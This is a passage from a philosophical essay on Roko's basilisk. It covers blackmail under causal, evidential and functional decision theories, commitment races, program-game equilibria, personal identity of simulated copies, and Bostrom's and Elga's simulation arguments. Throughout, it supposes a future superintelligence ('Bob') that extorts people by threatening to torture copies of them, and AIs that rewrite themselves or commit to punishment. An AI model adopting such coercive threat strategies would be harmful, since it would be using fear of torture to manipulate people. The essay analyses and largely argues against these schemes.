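Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who has information that incriminates both her and her victim. She has written a program that would publish the information, and each of them would lose $1 million as a result. Once the program is running, only the victim can stop it, by sending her $1,000 within 24 hours. The blackmailer predicts the victim's response perfectly, and she starts the program only if she expects the victim to pay.

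The program gives her the commitment that Bob lacks, since she has no later decision to make about whether to carry out the threat.

A causal reasoner who receives the blackmail letter pays, because the program is already running and losing $1,000 is better than losing $1 million. An evidential reasoner also pays, because once the letter has arrived, learning that they paid would be better news than learning that they refused. The blackmailer foresees this and sends letters to both. Either reasoner would have paid beforehand to bind themselves to refusing.

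A functional reasoner compares what would happen under each answer her decision procedure could give. If it led her to pay, a blackmailer who predicts perfectly would foresee this, and she would lose $1,000. If it led her to refuse, he would foresee that too and never start the program, so she refuses.

If the blackmailer mistakes a refuser for someone who would pay 0.09% of the time, a refuser loses $900 on average, which is still better than losing $1,000 every time. At that rate, the functional reasoner refuses even after the letter arrives, knowing that this time she will lose the million. At an error rate of 0.11%, refusing would lose her $1,100 on average, so she would pay. (The paper prints 0.011%, which must be a slip, since the average loss would then be only $110.) The break-even rate is 0.1%, which is the loss from giving in ($1,000) divided by the threatened harm ($1,000,000).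 Alice's threshold of one in ten comes from the same division.

Anyone who thinks it irrational to take the box with the bomb in MacAskill's example will object to this refusal for the same reason. That objection applies to someone who already has the letter, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to want to be the sort of person who receives one.

### Retro blackmail

In an earlier example from Soares and Fallenstein, the victim is an AI that has grown rich on the stock market. A researcher who has its source code can release a virus that would cost each of them $150 million unless the AI pays $100 million to deactivate it. The researcher dislikes risk and will release the virus only if confident the AI will pay.

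If the AI is a causal reasoner and sees the danger before the researcher obtains its code, it will rewrite itself to refuse, because the rewrite will cause the researcher to predict a refusal. In *retro blackmail*, however, the researcher already has the original code when the AI gets the chance to rewrite itself. The researcher knows about this chance and tries to predict what the AI will do with it.

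The causal AI now chooses not to rewrite itself, because it reasons that it can't influence the copy of itself that the researcher is studying. If the copy would choose the rewrite, the researcher won't release the virus anyway. If the copy would decline, the researcher will release it, and an AI that had rewritten itself to refuse would lose $150 million instead of $100 million. An AI that was certain its copy would decline would even pay $49 million to avoid being rewritten. The researcher foresees this, releases the virus and collects the money.

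An updateless AI, used here in place of a functional one, reasons that the copy faces the same question and will give the same answer. If the AI accepts the rewrite, so does the copy, and the researcher has no reason to release the virus. The AI doesn't strictly need the rewrite, since it would refuse the threat without one.

Soares and Fallenstein describe a procedure that starts from the best outcome and looks for a proof that some policy leads to it. The possible outcomes, in millions of dollars, are 0, −100 and −150. The procedure finds no proof that paying leads to 0, because the researcher blackmails agents who would pay. It finds a proof that refusing leads to 0, so it chooses to refuse. Choosing a policy is not enough by itself, because an AI that chooses policies but considers only their physical effects refuses ordinary blackmail and pays in the retro version.

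Soares and Fallenstein do not work through the evidential case, though they note that evidential agents also have trouble with self-modification. An AI that reasons evidentially could accept the rewrite, because accepting would be good news about the copy. If it had not accepted by the time the virus was out, it would pay.

| Reasoner | Mechanical blackmail, after the letter | Retro blackmail, offered the rewrite | Retro blackmail, virus released |
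|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Pays | Declines | Pays |
| Evidential | Pays | Can accept | Pays if it has not bound itself |
| Updateless or functional | Refuses | Accepts, though it has no need to | Refuses |

Alice is in a better position than the AI in retro blackmail, because Bob doesn't exist yet and nobody has taken a copy of her that she can no longer influence. If in 2026 she adopts a policy of refusing threats, the records Bob reads in 2060 can show it. Even a causal reasoner has reason to adopt a policy that will cause a later threatener to leave her alone.

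### Yudkowsky's advice and the missing proof

Yudkowsky recommended refusal in a 2010 comment on Roko's post, which LessWrong reproduces. He described an "obvious equilibrium" in which people make every mutually beneficial acausal trade and ignore every attempt at acausal blackmail. He gave no formal proof, and said that one would have to wait for a more developed version of timeless decision theory.

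He also suggested that a friendly superintelligence could cancel out whatever people did in response to real blackmail, so that threateners would gain nothing even from victims who gave in. This would work against a distant threatener, but not if Bob himself were the first superintelligence.

The equilibrium Yudkowsky had in mind exists, but so does the one in which Alice helps because Bob plans to punish her if she doesn't. Backward reasoning rules out the second equilibrium only if Bob can't commit himself to punishing her. If he can, some other argument is needed to favour refusal.

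Later research has examined agents that can read each other's programs. In the simplest example, each player in a prisoner's dilemma submits a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Neither player can gain by switching to a different program, so both cooperate.

DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, prove a much more general result for players whose commitments, and what they reveal about themselves, can depend on each other's commitments. The result is a "folk theorem", a proof that a very wide range of outcomes can be stable. An outcome can be an equilibrium as long as the players can bring it about and each gets at least as much as they could secure if the others did their worst.

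If Alice and Bob could read each other perfectly, the theorem would allow both a successful threat and an ignored one as equilibria. The worst Bob can do to Alice is plan to punish a refusal. Her best response is then to help, which leaves her with −10. The worst Alice can do to Bob is refuse, which leaves him with 0. Giving in is worth −10 to her and 50 to him, so it meets both minimums. The outcome in which she refuses and he leaves her alone also meets them. Only the outcome in which she refuses and he punishes her does not.

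*Factors of extortion scenarios* reached a similar conclusion informally. A victim with visible source code might show that she will never give in, but a threatener might just as plausibly show that he will always follow through. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites work by Kovarik and colleagues on agents that can give up some of their payoff to simulate each other. Simulation helps them cooperate if distrust is the only obstacle, but it can leave them worse off by enabling new threats.

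When several outcomes are equilibria, the players may fail to settle on the same one. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two AI assistants arranging a meeting. Each insists on its employer's favourite time because it expects the other to yield, and the meeting never happens. The paper's remedy is a program that works out what would happen if both sides stuck to their demands and, if the result would be wasteful, renegotiates to a better outcome that the other program also accepts.

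Under fairly mild assumptions about what players expect of each other, they prefer programs that allow renegotiation. Each player is then guaranteed at least the lowest payoff they could get in any efficient outcome, meaning one where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. For Alice, that payoff is −10, so the method could save her from torture but doesn't guarantee that she keeps the 10.

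### If the threatener commits first

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and the one who swerves loses. If one driver visibly throws her steering wheel out of the window, the other has to swerve or crash. But if both drivers do this at the same time, neither can swerve, and they crash.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that agents who care only about future consequences have a reason to race each other to commit first. They threaten anyone they expect to yield, and they yield to anyone who has already made a credible commitment. If Bob commits to punishing before Alice commits to refusing, she has to choose between −10 for yielding and −100 for refusing, and her policy seems to have come too late.

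An agent commits "first" if the other learns of its commitment while still deciding what to do, regardless of which commits earlier in time. This gives an advantage to the agent who is worse at predicting. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with a game where a human and a powerful AI each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each gets the number of dollars they wrote; otherwise both get nothing. The human writes 9, trusting the AI to predict this, and the AI does best by writing 1.

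Bob may be able to predict Alice extremely well, while she can tell almost nothing about him. That puts her in the position of the human who writes 9. Bob can learn that she refuses threats and adjust, but she can't respond to his commitments because she can't detect them.

Bob could try to get around this by resolving to punish people especially harshly for deciding to ignore threats. Alice could decide to ignore that threat too, and he could resolve to punish her for that, and so on. The folk theorem doesn't determine who would win. But Alice would have to know about each of Bob's resolutions before it could influence her, and the bluff argument gives strong reasons to doubt that she could know about them.

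Yudkowsky has proposed a way to resist greedy demands without always refusing them. It uses the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything (Yudkowsky 2016, *Ultimatum Game*).

Suppose the second player thinks an even split of $10 is fair, but the first demands $6. According to *Probabilistic Negotiation*, Yudkowsky's solution is to accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The first player can then expect slightly less than $5, and would have done better to propose an even split. Committing to the demand early doesn't help the first player. The second player gets about $3.33 on average, which is less than the $4 she would get by always accepting but more than she would get by always refusing. She also avoids wiping out the other player's entire gain over what may have been an honest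 mistake.

Bob's fair share of Alice's 10 is presumably nothing, so her equivalent policy is to make sure his threat gains him nothing. If she would never help a harmless Bob, he breaks even on a policy of punishing her refusals when she gives in one time in eleven. If she gives in slightly less often than that, he loses by threatening her, so she can remove his motive without refusing every time.

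Partial refusal also limits the damage when people disagree about what is fair. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each commit to punishing bullies severely, but with slightly different ideas of what counts as bullying. A demand that seems reasonable to one looks like an attack to the other, and they end up at war. If two players in the ultimatum game disagree about whether $5 or $6 is fair, Yudkowsky's method makes the deal fail only about one time in six.

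The general problem remains open. A post from April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), argued that an agent can resist this kind of influence by committing itself before it simulates the other side. Its author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thought the method might stop a small overlap between two sides' demands from escalating into disaster.

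### Threateners who punish anyway

Refusing every threat works by removing the threatener's motive, so it can't protect Alice from a Bob who would punish her regardless. He might be spiteful, or his builders might have given him a rule to punish people whether or not doing so influences anyone.

Refusing can still be the better policy if agents who don't care about Alice's policy are rare enough, though the harsher the punishment, the rarer they have to be. This limits the argument for refusal, because her policy can't lower *q* below the chance that Bob is one of them. Whether she should let very small probabilities guide her is a separate question.

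A threatener may also be unsure what the target will do. In a forum discussion called *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?*, one user argues that people should ignore acausal blackmail for the same reason they ignore ordinary blackmail. Another replies that a blackmailer who makes a threat has worked out that there is some chance the target will give in. The first user answers that this doesn't give the blackmailer a reason to follow through if the target refuses.

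That answer is right about a causal Bob, but not about an updateless one. An updateless Bob can find a threat worthwhile even if it will probably fail, and if he punishes refusals only rarely, the threat needs hardly any chance of success. To be deterred, he would need to be almost certain that the threat had no effect on her, so a vague reputation for stubbornness would not be enough.

Bob might also threaten a whole population at once. Suppose one person in ten gives in because of the threat and the other nine refuse. For every ten people, Bob gains 50 and loses 45 by punishing the refusers, so he comes out ahead even though most people don't give in. Alice's refusal wouldn't protect her if he treated everyone alike. But he would do better to spare people whose records show that they would have refused any threat, since he would avoid losing 5 on each. Refusal therefore protects an individual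 best when Bob can tell people apart. It also protects everyone if almost nobody gives in.

### Whether a person can keep to the policy

Unlike the agents in these examples, people can't rewrite their own programs. Someone who swears never to give in to threats may change her mind when she becomes frightened enough. Some years ago, Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless from then on, and he was later glad that he couldn't bind himself.

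A person facing a gunman might need some such binding, because by then giving in is the better choice. Alice needs much less, because nobody is there to force her and she can refuse Bob by carrying on with her life. If she never helps him, he gains nothing from her, whether or not she has vowed to refuse.

Her weakness is that she could give in later. If Bob sees from his records that she spent years on the verge of helping and that a little more fear would have persuaded her, he might conclude that threatening people like her is worthwhile. A habit of ignoring such demands would be better evidence of her policy than a dramatic promise she struggled to keep.

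Alice can still adopt the policy after she has heard the argument, because Bob has made no prediction and sent her no message. Another person wrote the essay or web page she read. In mechanical blackmail, by contrast, the letter's arrival shows that the blackmailer has already made her prediction and started a program, so a victim who resolves to refuse only then may still lose the million.

An updateless Bob could nevertheless choose his policy as though he had not yet learned what Alice decided, relying instead on how people like her were likely to respond. A resolution she made after hearing the argument would still count in her favour if he could have foreseen it from her character and beliefs. If it was an unlikely change of heart, he might ignore it and punish her under a policy meant for more compliant people. Her policy could come too late in this way, but only if Bob is updateless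 and can also overcome the problem that she cannot read him.

### Telling threats from offers

To follow Yudkowsky's advice, Alice must be able to tell blackmail from a mutually beneficial deal. Both can take the form "help me and you will be better off than if you don't", so she needs a baseline to compare the outcomes with.

Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion" distinguishes threats from offers by comparing them with the normal and expected course of events. A proposal is a threat if what the speaker says he will do would leave you worse off than that baseline, and an offer if it would leave you better off. But "expected" can mean what would probably happen or what morality requires. When the two differ, Nozick used whichever the recipient would prefer.

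Suppose Bob can cure ageing and decides to treat only the people who helped create him. If the baseline is a world without Bob, Alice would have grown old and died, so he is offering her a treatment worth 100 to her for 10. But if the baseline is what a decent superintelligence would do, which is to treat everyone, he is threatening to withhold something she should have had. Alice would prefer to get the treatment without helping, so if morality requires Bob to give it to her, his proposal is a threat under Nozick's rule.

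*Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests distinguishing threats from offers by what the other agent would do if it were simply pursuing its own interests. Bob's proposal is a threat if he likes people to be healthy, because he would then treat everyone by default. It is an offer if he doesn't care and treatment uses resources he wants for something else.

According to the essay itself, this baseline can give awkward results. A law that punishes people for failing to rescue someone in an emergency would count as extortion if selfish people would not normally help. Yet most people benefit from such a law, which may be why they consider it legitimate. The benevolent agent in Roko's post could claim to be enforcing a similar duty, since people die while waiting for it to exist, but its law would come too late to influence anyone.

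A more useful test for Alice is what Bob would do to someone he knew would never respond to him. If he would give that person the treatment, Alice can refuse and still get it without losing 10, so she should treat the proposal as a threat. If he would let that person age and die, she gains nothing by refusing, and the proposal may be worth accepting. This test fits the policy's purpose, which is to avoid giving Bob a reason to make her worse off. However, she would need to know more about him than people now can.

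A rule against giving in to threats would not cover schemes that get money from people without threatening or offering anything. Yudkowsky and Soares describe one such scheme, in which you hear a rumour that your house has termites, which would mean $1 million in damage. An honest predictor who knows the truth then sends you a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor sends it only if the house is free of termites and you would pay, or if it has termites and you would not. An evidential reasoner pays, because paying would be evidence that the house is free of termites. Causal and functional reasoners refuse, because their choice has no effect on whether the house has termites.

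Even if Alice could be sure that Bob's proposal was an offer, she would still have to judge whether he would keep his side of it. A participant in the forum discussion reports meeting two people who hoped a future AI would reward them for projects that made its creation more likely. But a reward has the same problem as a punishment, because the AI could deliver it only after their help had already had its effect.

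## Whether the person punished would be you

Bob can punish Alice only if she exists when he does it. Suppose she dies in 2050 and his builders switch him on in 2060. In this version, he punishes a copy of her, and premise 6 requires the copy to be Alice herself or someone she has reason to care about.

People often object that the person Bob would punish does not exist, which can mean several things. It may mean only that the person doesn't exist yet. That is true but not very reassuring, because people can already do things that will hurt a child born next year. It may also mean that nothing Bob does to the copy in 2060 will change what Alice chose in 2026. That is also true, and it counts against his having a reason to punish, but the punishment would hurt just as much.

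In the version of the objection that bears on premise 6, the copy would be a different person from Alice, because she lacks the connection to Alice that would make them the same person. Whether that is right depends on what makes someone at one time the same person as someone at another.

### The teletransporter

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a machine that scans his body on Earth, destroys it and radios the information to Mars, where another machine builds an exact replica out of new matter. The replica remembers pressing the button that started the scan and has the cut on his lip from that morning's shave. Some people regard this as a fast way to travel. Others think Parfit dies on Earth and somebody just like him wakes up on Mars.

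In a second version, the scanner leaves Parfit's body intact but damages his heart, so he has only a few days to live. He talks by video link to his replica, who promises to look after his children and finish his book. Parfit and the replica now seem to be two people, since the replica feels nothing when Parfit pinches himself.

Two white billiard balls can be exactly alike and still be two balls. If someone paints one of them red, it looks different but is still the same ball. Philosophers call exact likeness "qualitative identity" and being the same thing "numerical identity". A perfect copy of Alice is by definition exactly like her. Chivers's summary of the basilisk, which West Coast Stat Views quotes, adds the disputed claim that such a copy "would essentially be you".

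Bob's copy of Alice would sincerely insist that she was Alice whether or not she was, so asking her won't settle the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* describes a machine that reads off a person's complete state in one box and assembles a duplicate in another. Both wake up with the same memories and the same grounds for believing that they are the original.

### Four accounts of personal identity

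On the simplest account, a person lasts as long as their body does or, in Parfit's version, as long as enough of their brain survives as the brain of the later person. Animalism, a related view, holds that people are biological organisms and persist as organisms do. On either view the copy is not Alice, because her brain and body decayed before Bob could do anything with them. Parfit mentions Christians who insist on burial because they believe that if someone burnt their bodies and scattered the ashes, even God could make only a replica.

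One advantage of animalism is that people certainly look like organisms. It also fits the ordinary belief that each of us was once a foetus, even though nobody has any psychological link with a 12-week-old foetus. It is least attractive in the case of brain transplants. If surgeons moved Alice's brain into another head, the recipient would have her memories and plans, but most animalists would say that Alice was the organism left without a brain.

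Cases like this lead many people to think that a person goes where her mind goes. According to the encyclopedia, most philosophers who have written on personal identity since the early twentieth century accept some form of this view. In Parfit's version, a person has a direct psychological connection to her earlier self when she remembers an experience, carries out an earlier intention, or keeps a belief or desire. She is strongly connected from one day to the next if she has at least half as many of these connections as nearly every actual person has over a day. Hardly anyone is strongly connected to themselves twenty years ago, so Parfit requires only an overlapping chain of strong connections, which he calls psychological continuity. This continuity must also have the right kind of cause, and it must not branch into two people.

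Whether the copy is Alice depends on what must cause the psychological continuity between them. If it must be the normal cause, the continued existence of the brain, the copy is not Alice. If any reliable cause is enough, Parfit's replica on Mars is Parfit, and a good enough copy of Alice could be Alice. The most permissive version allows any cause, reliable or not.

Nozick (1981) argued in *Personal Identity through Time* that to be Alice, a later person must continue her closely enough, and more closely than anyone else does. The later person's traits must result from hers as well as resemble them. A duplicate of a living person is therefore not that person, because the original is a closer continuer. But Nozick thought that if someone's brain patterns were transferred to a blank brain as he died, he could live on in the new body. He did not think the causal link had to be unbroken in time,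 so the ten years between Alice's death and Bob's arrival need not matter.

Under rules about branching and competition, if Bob makes two equally good copies of Alice, neither is Alice, because they can't both be her and neither has the better claim. Punishing both copies would therefore not punish Alice. But she would be foolish to take comfort in the possibility that Bob will make a second copy. Parfit drew on similar cases to argue that identity is not what people should care about.

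Nozick was reluctant to treat branching as death. Cooper (2008) explains in *Nozick, Parfit, and Platonic Glasses* that Nozick thought a person could see each branch as herself because that is the nearest thing to survival available. Parfit called this wishful thinking. Cooper defends Nozick's view by arguing that the value of holding a belief can help make it rational. Even if Cooper is right, this defence gives Alice no reason to identify with copies whose only prospect is torture, since believing that she would be them could only distress her.

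The pattern view drops the causal requirement and holds that a person is a pattern of information, so any exact match is that person. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* attributes a similar view to Yudkowsky, that another instance of you is really you and not a twin. It traces the idea to the Extropians mailing list, where people discussed duplicating minds in the 1990s. The view can't require a person's pattern to stay exactly the same, because Alice's own pattern changes every day, and the copy's would change as soon as Bob hurt her.

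The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects technology to copy his pattern as accurately as he likes. But in *Who am I + What am I*, he finds it hard to say that the copy would be him, because someone could make it while he slept and he would still be there in the morning. A supporter of the pattern view can answer that he would then be in two places, but has to explain how both could be him if one feels a pinch and the other doesn't.

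### Three ways to make a copy

A full scan of Alice's brain would give Bob the best copy. Her brain will have decayed by 2060, so he can't make the scan himself. Someone else would have to make it while she was alive or soon after her death, and she could refuse.

An old scan would raise further doubts. Nozick considered a person whose old body survives for a while after part of his brain is transplanted into a new one. If the old body survives for a minute, he could still be the person in the new body, but if it survives for three years, he dies with the old one. By similar reasoning, if Alice was scanned in 2040 and died ten years later, the scan would give Bob only a duplicate of her younger self.

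Without a scan, Bob would have to rebuild her from what she left behind. *The Diachronic Self* (2014) imagines people in 2330 doing this for the philosopher Francis Bacon by using vast computers to trace the effects of his life backwards. They can do so only because physicists have overthrown quantum uncertainty and can calculate the past exactly. *The Diachronic Self* argues that the new man would be Bacon, because Bacon's traits explain both why he exists and why he is the way he is. Anyone who thinks identity requires a reliable cause will disagree, since the new Bacon would not have existed if a few people had wanted something else. The same objection could apply to a stored scan that sits unused until Bob decides to run it.

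The real Bob can't count on calculating the past exactly. Alice's memories and character depend on the fine structure of her brain, and a single memory may involve changes in many cells. After her death that structure breaks down and its matter scatters. Even if the exact state of every particle still determined her brain's past structure, nobody would have recorded that state, and some of the traces would have left Earth as light that Bob could never catch. RationalWiki's contributors object that he would have to reverse entropy, the tendency of orderly arrangements to decay into disordered ones. In the same way, someone who finds a puddle can't work out the shape of the ice cube it came from.

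Her letters, photographs and bank records may survive, but they fit many possible people. Suppose they leave just a hundred yes-or-no facts about her mind open. Then 2¹⁰⁰ possible people, or about 10³⁰, match the records. If Bob guesses each fact independently with 90% accuracy, his chance of getting them all right is about 1 in 38,000. With a real mind, he would have to guess far more than a hundred facts.

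He may not need to get everything right, because people survive forgetting a lot. A copy with ninety of the hundred facts correct could be close enough for a lenient theory. But correct guesses can have the wrong cause. Parfit describes a climber who is knocked unconscious in a fall, and whose companion later tells him what the companion had shouted just before it. Years afterwards the climber seems to remember hearing the shout. He did hear it, but this isn't a memory of it, because the impression comes from what his companion told him.

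If Bob gives the copy a memory of a childhood afternoon at the beach because most children in Alice's town had one, Alice's own afternoon there did not help cause that memory. Nozick also required the earlier person to be the later one's closest predecessor. If Bob filled the gaps with memories from a scan of Alice's sister, the copy might continue the sister more closely than it continued Alice.

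An exact match could also occur without Alice's records. The physicist Frank Tipler proposed that our distant descendants could resurrect the dead by creating every possible person. Nozick imagined molecules coming together by accident in the configuration of a dying person's brain. He denied that the result would be that person, because it doesn't arise out of the original. *The Diachronic Self* denies for the same reason that Tipler's duplicates would be the people who died.

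The philosophers Daniel Kolak and Raymond Martin defended the opposite view by imagining a universe that flickers on and off. Between moments, a device generates endless random sequences and keeps only those that fit the moment before. If scientists discovered that our universe works like this, people would presumably still think of themselves as the same people. But the device selects each moment because it fits the previous one, so the earlier moment helps to explain the later one, which isn't true when the match is due to chance.

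| Account | Copy from a full scan | Copy rebuilt from records | Chance match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily or biological continuity | Not Alice | Not Alice | Not Alice |
| Psychological continuity, normal cause | Not Alice | Not Alice | Not Alice |
| Psychological continuity, any reliable cause | Alice, if storing and running the scan is reliable | Not Alice | Not Alice |
| Psychological continuity, any cause linking the two | Alice | Alice, if accurate enough | Not Alice |
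| Closest continuer | Alice, if the scan is recent and she has no equal rival | Doubtful | Not Alice |
| Pattern | Alice | Alice, if the match is exact | Alice |

So Bob can punish Alice herself if he has a good scan of her, according to accounts of personal identity that many philosophers accept. If he has only her records, he probably can't, unless the account is very permissive and he guesses the missing details very accurately.

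RationalWiki reports that some LessWrong users have tried to work out how to erase the evidence of their lives so that no AI could rebuild them. Erasing it would make a copy built from records less accurate, but such a copy would probably be too inaccurate to be them anyway. It would not protect them from a copy that matched them by chance, which only the pattern view counts as the same person. On that view, they would have a bigger problem in an infinite universe, where duplicates of a person's brain would arise naturally (Zuboff 1990). Some of Alice's duplicates would presumably come to terrible ends there whatever she decides about Bob.

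### Fearing pain after a great change

*The Self and the Future* (Williams, 1970) approaches personal identity through fear. It begins with a machine that swaps the information in two people's brains. Afterwards, one body will receive $100,000 and the other will be tortured. If you are one of the two people and choose selfishly before the swap, it seems wise to send the money to the other body, because the person in that body will remember being you and will be glad of your choice. This suggests that Alice should identify with whoever ends up with her memories, which could be Bob's copy.

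Williams then describes your side of the same swap differently. A man who has you in his power announces that he will torture you tomorrow. He says he will wipe your memory first, which doesn't make you feel any better. He adds that he will change your character and give you false memories that fit the life of another living person, copied directly from that person's brain. None of this seems a reason to stop being afraid. Finally, he says he will put your memories into the other person, but that changes only what happens to someone else.

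Described this way, the swap suggests that you should fear for your present body, whatever memories it has. Alice would then have nothing to fear, because by 2060 there will be no body of hers for Bob to hurt. Williams admitted that he did not know which choice would be wise. Ninan (2021) notes in *Williams on the self and the future* that Williams thought imagining such a case from the outside favours psychological continuity, while imagining it from the inside favours the body.

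People who worry about the basilisk may vividly imagine waking up as the copy. Williams pointed out that imagining a future pain as your own already assumes that you will be there to feel it, so the exercise can't show that the copy would be Alice, however frightening it is.

Parfit thought the question sometimes has no answer. He imagined surgeons replacing more and more of his cells with cells like Greta Garbo's, until the resulting person was exactly like her. He would survive the loss of a few cells but not of all of them, and it is hard to believe one particular cell makes the difference. In the middle cases, he argued, we could know everything that happened, and there would be no further fact about whether the resulting person was him. A copy built partly from Alice's records and partly from guesswork might well be a middle case.

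Williams argued that if someone expects to be tortured, it doesn't help to tell them that there is no definite answer to whether the victim will be them. Alice can be afraid because she doesn't know whether Bob will hurt her, but it is hard to see what she should feel about a pain that is neither definitely hers nor definitely someone else's.

### Why the copy may not have to be Alice

Parfit argued that what matters in survival is psychological connectedness or continuity, with any cause, rather than identity. On this view, the man with the failing heart faces a prospect about as good as ordinary survival, even though he is plainly not his replica on Mars. This is usually consoling, but it gives Alice reason to worry. If having a happy replica is about as good as surviving, having a tortured replica should be about as bad as being tortured.

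His argument depends on the claim that the cause of the continuity can't matter if the result is equally good. He compares an unusual cause to artificial eyes, which would be just as valuable as natural ones if they let a blind person see equally well. One objection, from MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, is that causes do sometimes matter. People care whether someone says a kind thing out of love or only to avoid hurting their feelings, even if the words are the same. The comparison with eyes doesn't show that we should treat survival like sight.

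Parfit's view also leaves Alice to decide how much to care about an imperfect copy. If the copy had half of her traits and Alice cared half as much about her, the loss of 100 would count as 50, and the threshold for helping would rise from one in ten to one in five. *The Diachronic Self* argues against setting concern by such a percentage, because it leaves out what else the later person is like. Someone who has merely lost half her traits and someone who has replaced that half with new interests and memories are both 50% connected to their earlier selves. Williams's example raises a different difficulty, because being told that you will lose half your memories before the torture would hardly halve your fear of it.

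Even if Alice rejects Parfit's view and is sure the copy will be someone else, the threat could still influence her, because people often give in to threats against others. Parents pay ransoms to protect their children, for example. Williams observed that fear requires one's own involvement in what is going to happen, while concern does not. RationalWiki therefore concludes too quickly that, if the copy is someone else, the punishment is irrelevant to Alice and Bob has no incentive to carry it out. West Coast Stat Views makes a similar mistake in arguing that a simulated character with your name needn't frighten you. If the copy is conscious, her pain is as real as anybody's, and premise 6 can be true without any theory of identity.

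How far this helps Bob depends on how much Alice cares about strangers. Let *w* be the weight she gives to a stranger's loss compared with her own. Helping is better only if *p*, the chance that refusal leads to punishment, is above 0.1/*w*. If she cares half as much about strangers as about herself, *p* has to be above one in five. If she cares a tenth as much or less, helping isn't the better choice even if punishment is certain. Bob can make up for this by threatening more people or worse torture, but he can't influence an entirely selfish Alice unless she thinks she might already be the copy.

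If Bob's threat relies on Alice's concern for others, he no longer needs her records or a theory about what makes her who she is. He could threaten a copy of her neighbour, or a new person who resembled nobody. Alice might care more about a copy of herself than about a stranger, as she might about a sister, but she could do so without the copy being her. Hearing the argument would no longer single her out as a future victim, because the victim could be anyone. The victim would also be innocent, because a copy who is not Alice never refused Bob anything. If Bob wanted to punish people for what they had done, he would have no reason to hurt the copy.

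A kidnapped child already exists, and paying the kidnapper can bring her home. The copy will exist only if Bob creates her, and he can do so only if somebody builds him. If Alice cares about the people he might torture, she has a reason to give in. But helping Bob would bring closer the day when he could create as many hostages as he liked, so she also has a reason to help stop anyone from building a machine that would make such threats.

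## Whether you might already be in the simulation

Whether a copy of Alice would be Alice matters less if she might already be a copy. Suppose that after 2060 Bob runs simulations of her life up to the moment she decides whether to help him. Each simulated Alice remembers a childhood, has read about the basilisk and faces the same choice. If the Alice who is deciding now is in one of these simulations, Bob already exists outside it and can hurt her as soon as she refuses.

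If the person deciding is already in the simulation, she would be the one punished for refusing, whatever her relation to the original person. She also wouldn't need an unusual decision theory to take the threat seriously, because her refusal would cause the punishment in the ordinary way. Armstrong's 2010 post described a threat of this general kind.

### Bostrom's simulation argument

The best-known reason for taking such possibilities seriously comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?" (2003). Bostrom assumed that a computer could be conscious if it ran the right program, and argued that at least one of these statements is true:

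1. Almost no civilizations at our level survive to the point where they could run many detailed simulations of their ancestors.
2. Almost none of the civilizations that reach that point want to run them.
3. Almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

Let *f*ₚ be the fraction of civilizations that reach that point, *f*ᵢ the fraction of those that want to run such simulations, and *N* the average number that an interested civilization runs. If each simulation contains about as many people as the history it reproduces, the fraction of people who live in simulations is

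*f*ₛᵢₘ = (*f*ₚ × *f*ᵢ × *N*) / (*f*ₚ × *f*ᵢ × *N* + 1).

If one civilization in a hundred becomes able to simulate its ancestors (*f*ₚ), one in a hundred of those is interested in doing so (*f*ᵢ), and each interested one runs a million simulations (*N*), the product is 100 and about 99% of people are simulated. Bostrom expected *N* to be enormous because he estimated that a computer with the mass of a planet could simulate the whole mental history of humankind in a second, using less than a millionth of its processing power. So the fraction of people who are simulated (*f*ₛᵢₘ) is very close to one unless *f*ₚ or *f*ᵢ is very close to zero.

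In 2011, Bostrom and Marcin Kulczycki reported a gap in the argument. If civilizations that never run simulations had far larger populations than those that do, most people could be unsimulated even though all three statements were false. They proposed two repairs that keep the argument's conclusion.

Bostrom suggested dividing one's confidence roughly equally between the three statements, which would give Alice about a one in three chance of living in a simulation. But the argument covers simulations run by anyone for any reason. At that probability, refusing is worse than losing 10 only if more than 30% of the simulated people in her position have a simulator who punishes refusal. Bostrom's argument gives her no reason to think the share is that high.

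### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

A case with a known simulator and a known demand comes closer to Alice's. The philosopher Adam Elga, in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), imagines Dr. Evil in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, about to destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force, which never misleads anyone, sends him a message that it has just created a duplicate of him in a replica of the battlestation. The duplicate is having exactly the same experiences, including reading this message. If the duplicate surrenders within ten minutes, the Force will treat him well. Otherwise it will torture him.

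Dr. Evil might reply that he doesn't care what happens to duplicates. Elga thinks he should surrender anyway, because he can't tell whether he is Dr. Evil or the duplicate. Both remember growing up as Dr. Evil, so he can't use his memories to work out which one he is.

Elga compares this to the case of O'Leary, a man locked in the trunk of his car. O'Leary knows that he will wake at 1:00 and again at 2:00, and that by 2:00 he will have forgotten the first awakening. When he wakes, he should think the two times equally likely, because he would remember no earlier awakening at either time. Elga's general principle, Indifference, applies when you know that several people, or one person at several times, have experiences you can't distinguish from your present ones. It says you should give equal credence to being in each of those positions.

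Suppose Alice knows that there are nine simulated Alices and one original, and that Bob will punish every simulated Alice who refuses. If she considers herself equally likely to be any of the ten, her probability of being simulated is 0.9.

| Who she is | Chance | If she helps | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original | 0.1 | −10 | 0 |
| One of the nine simulated Alices | 0.9 | −10 | −100 |
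| Expected value | | −10 | −90 |

Helping looks much better, and even a causal reasoner would choose it. Bob could achieve this with one copy instead of nine, because her chance of being simulated would then be a half and she would lose 50 on average by refusing.

However, Dr. Evil knows that his duplicate exists, while Alice only suspects that Bob will run simulations of her. Elga restricts Indifference to people in the same possible world. Without that restriction, you would have to think you are as likely to be a brain in a vat as to be living your actual life, which Elga calls absurd.

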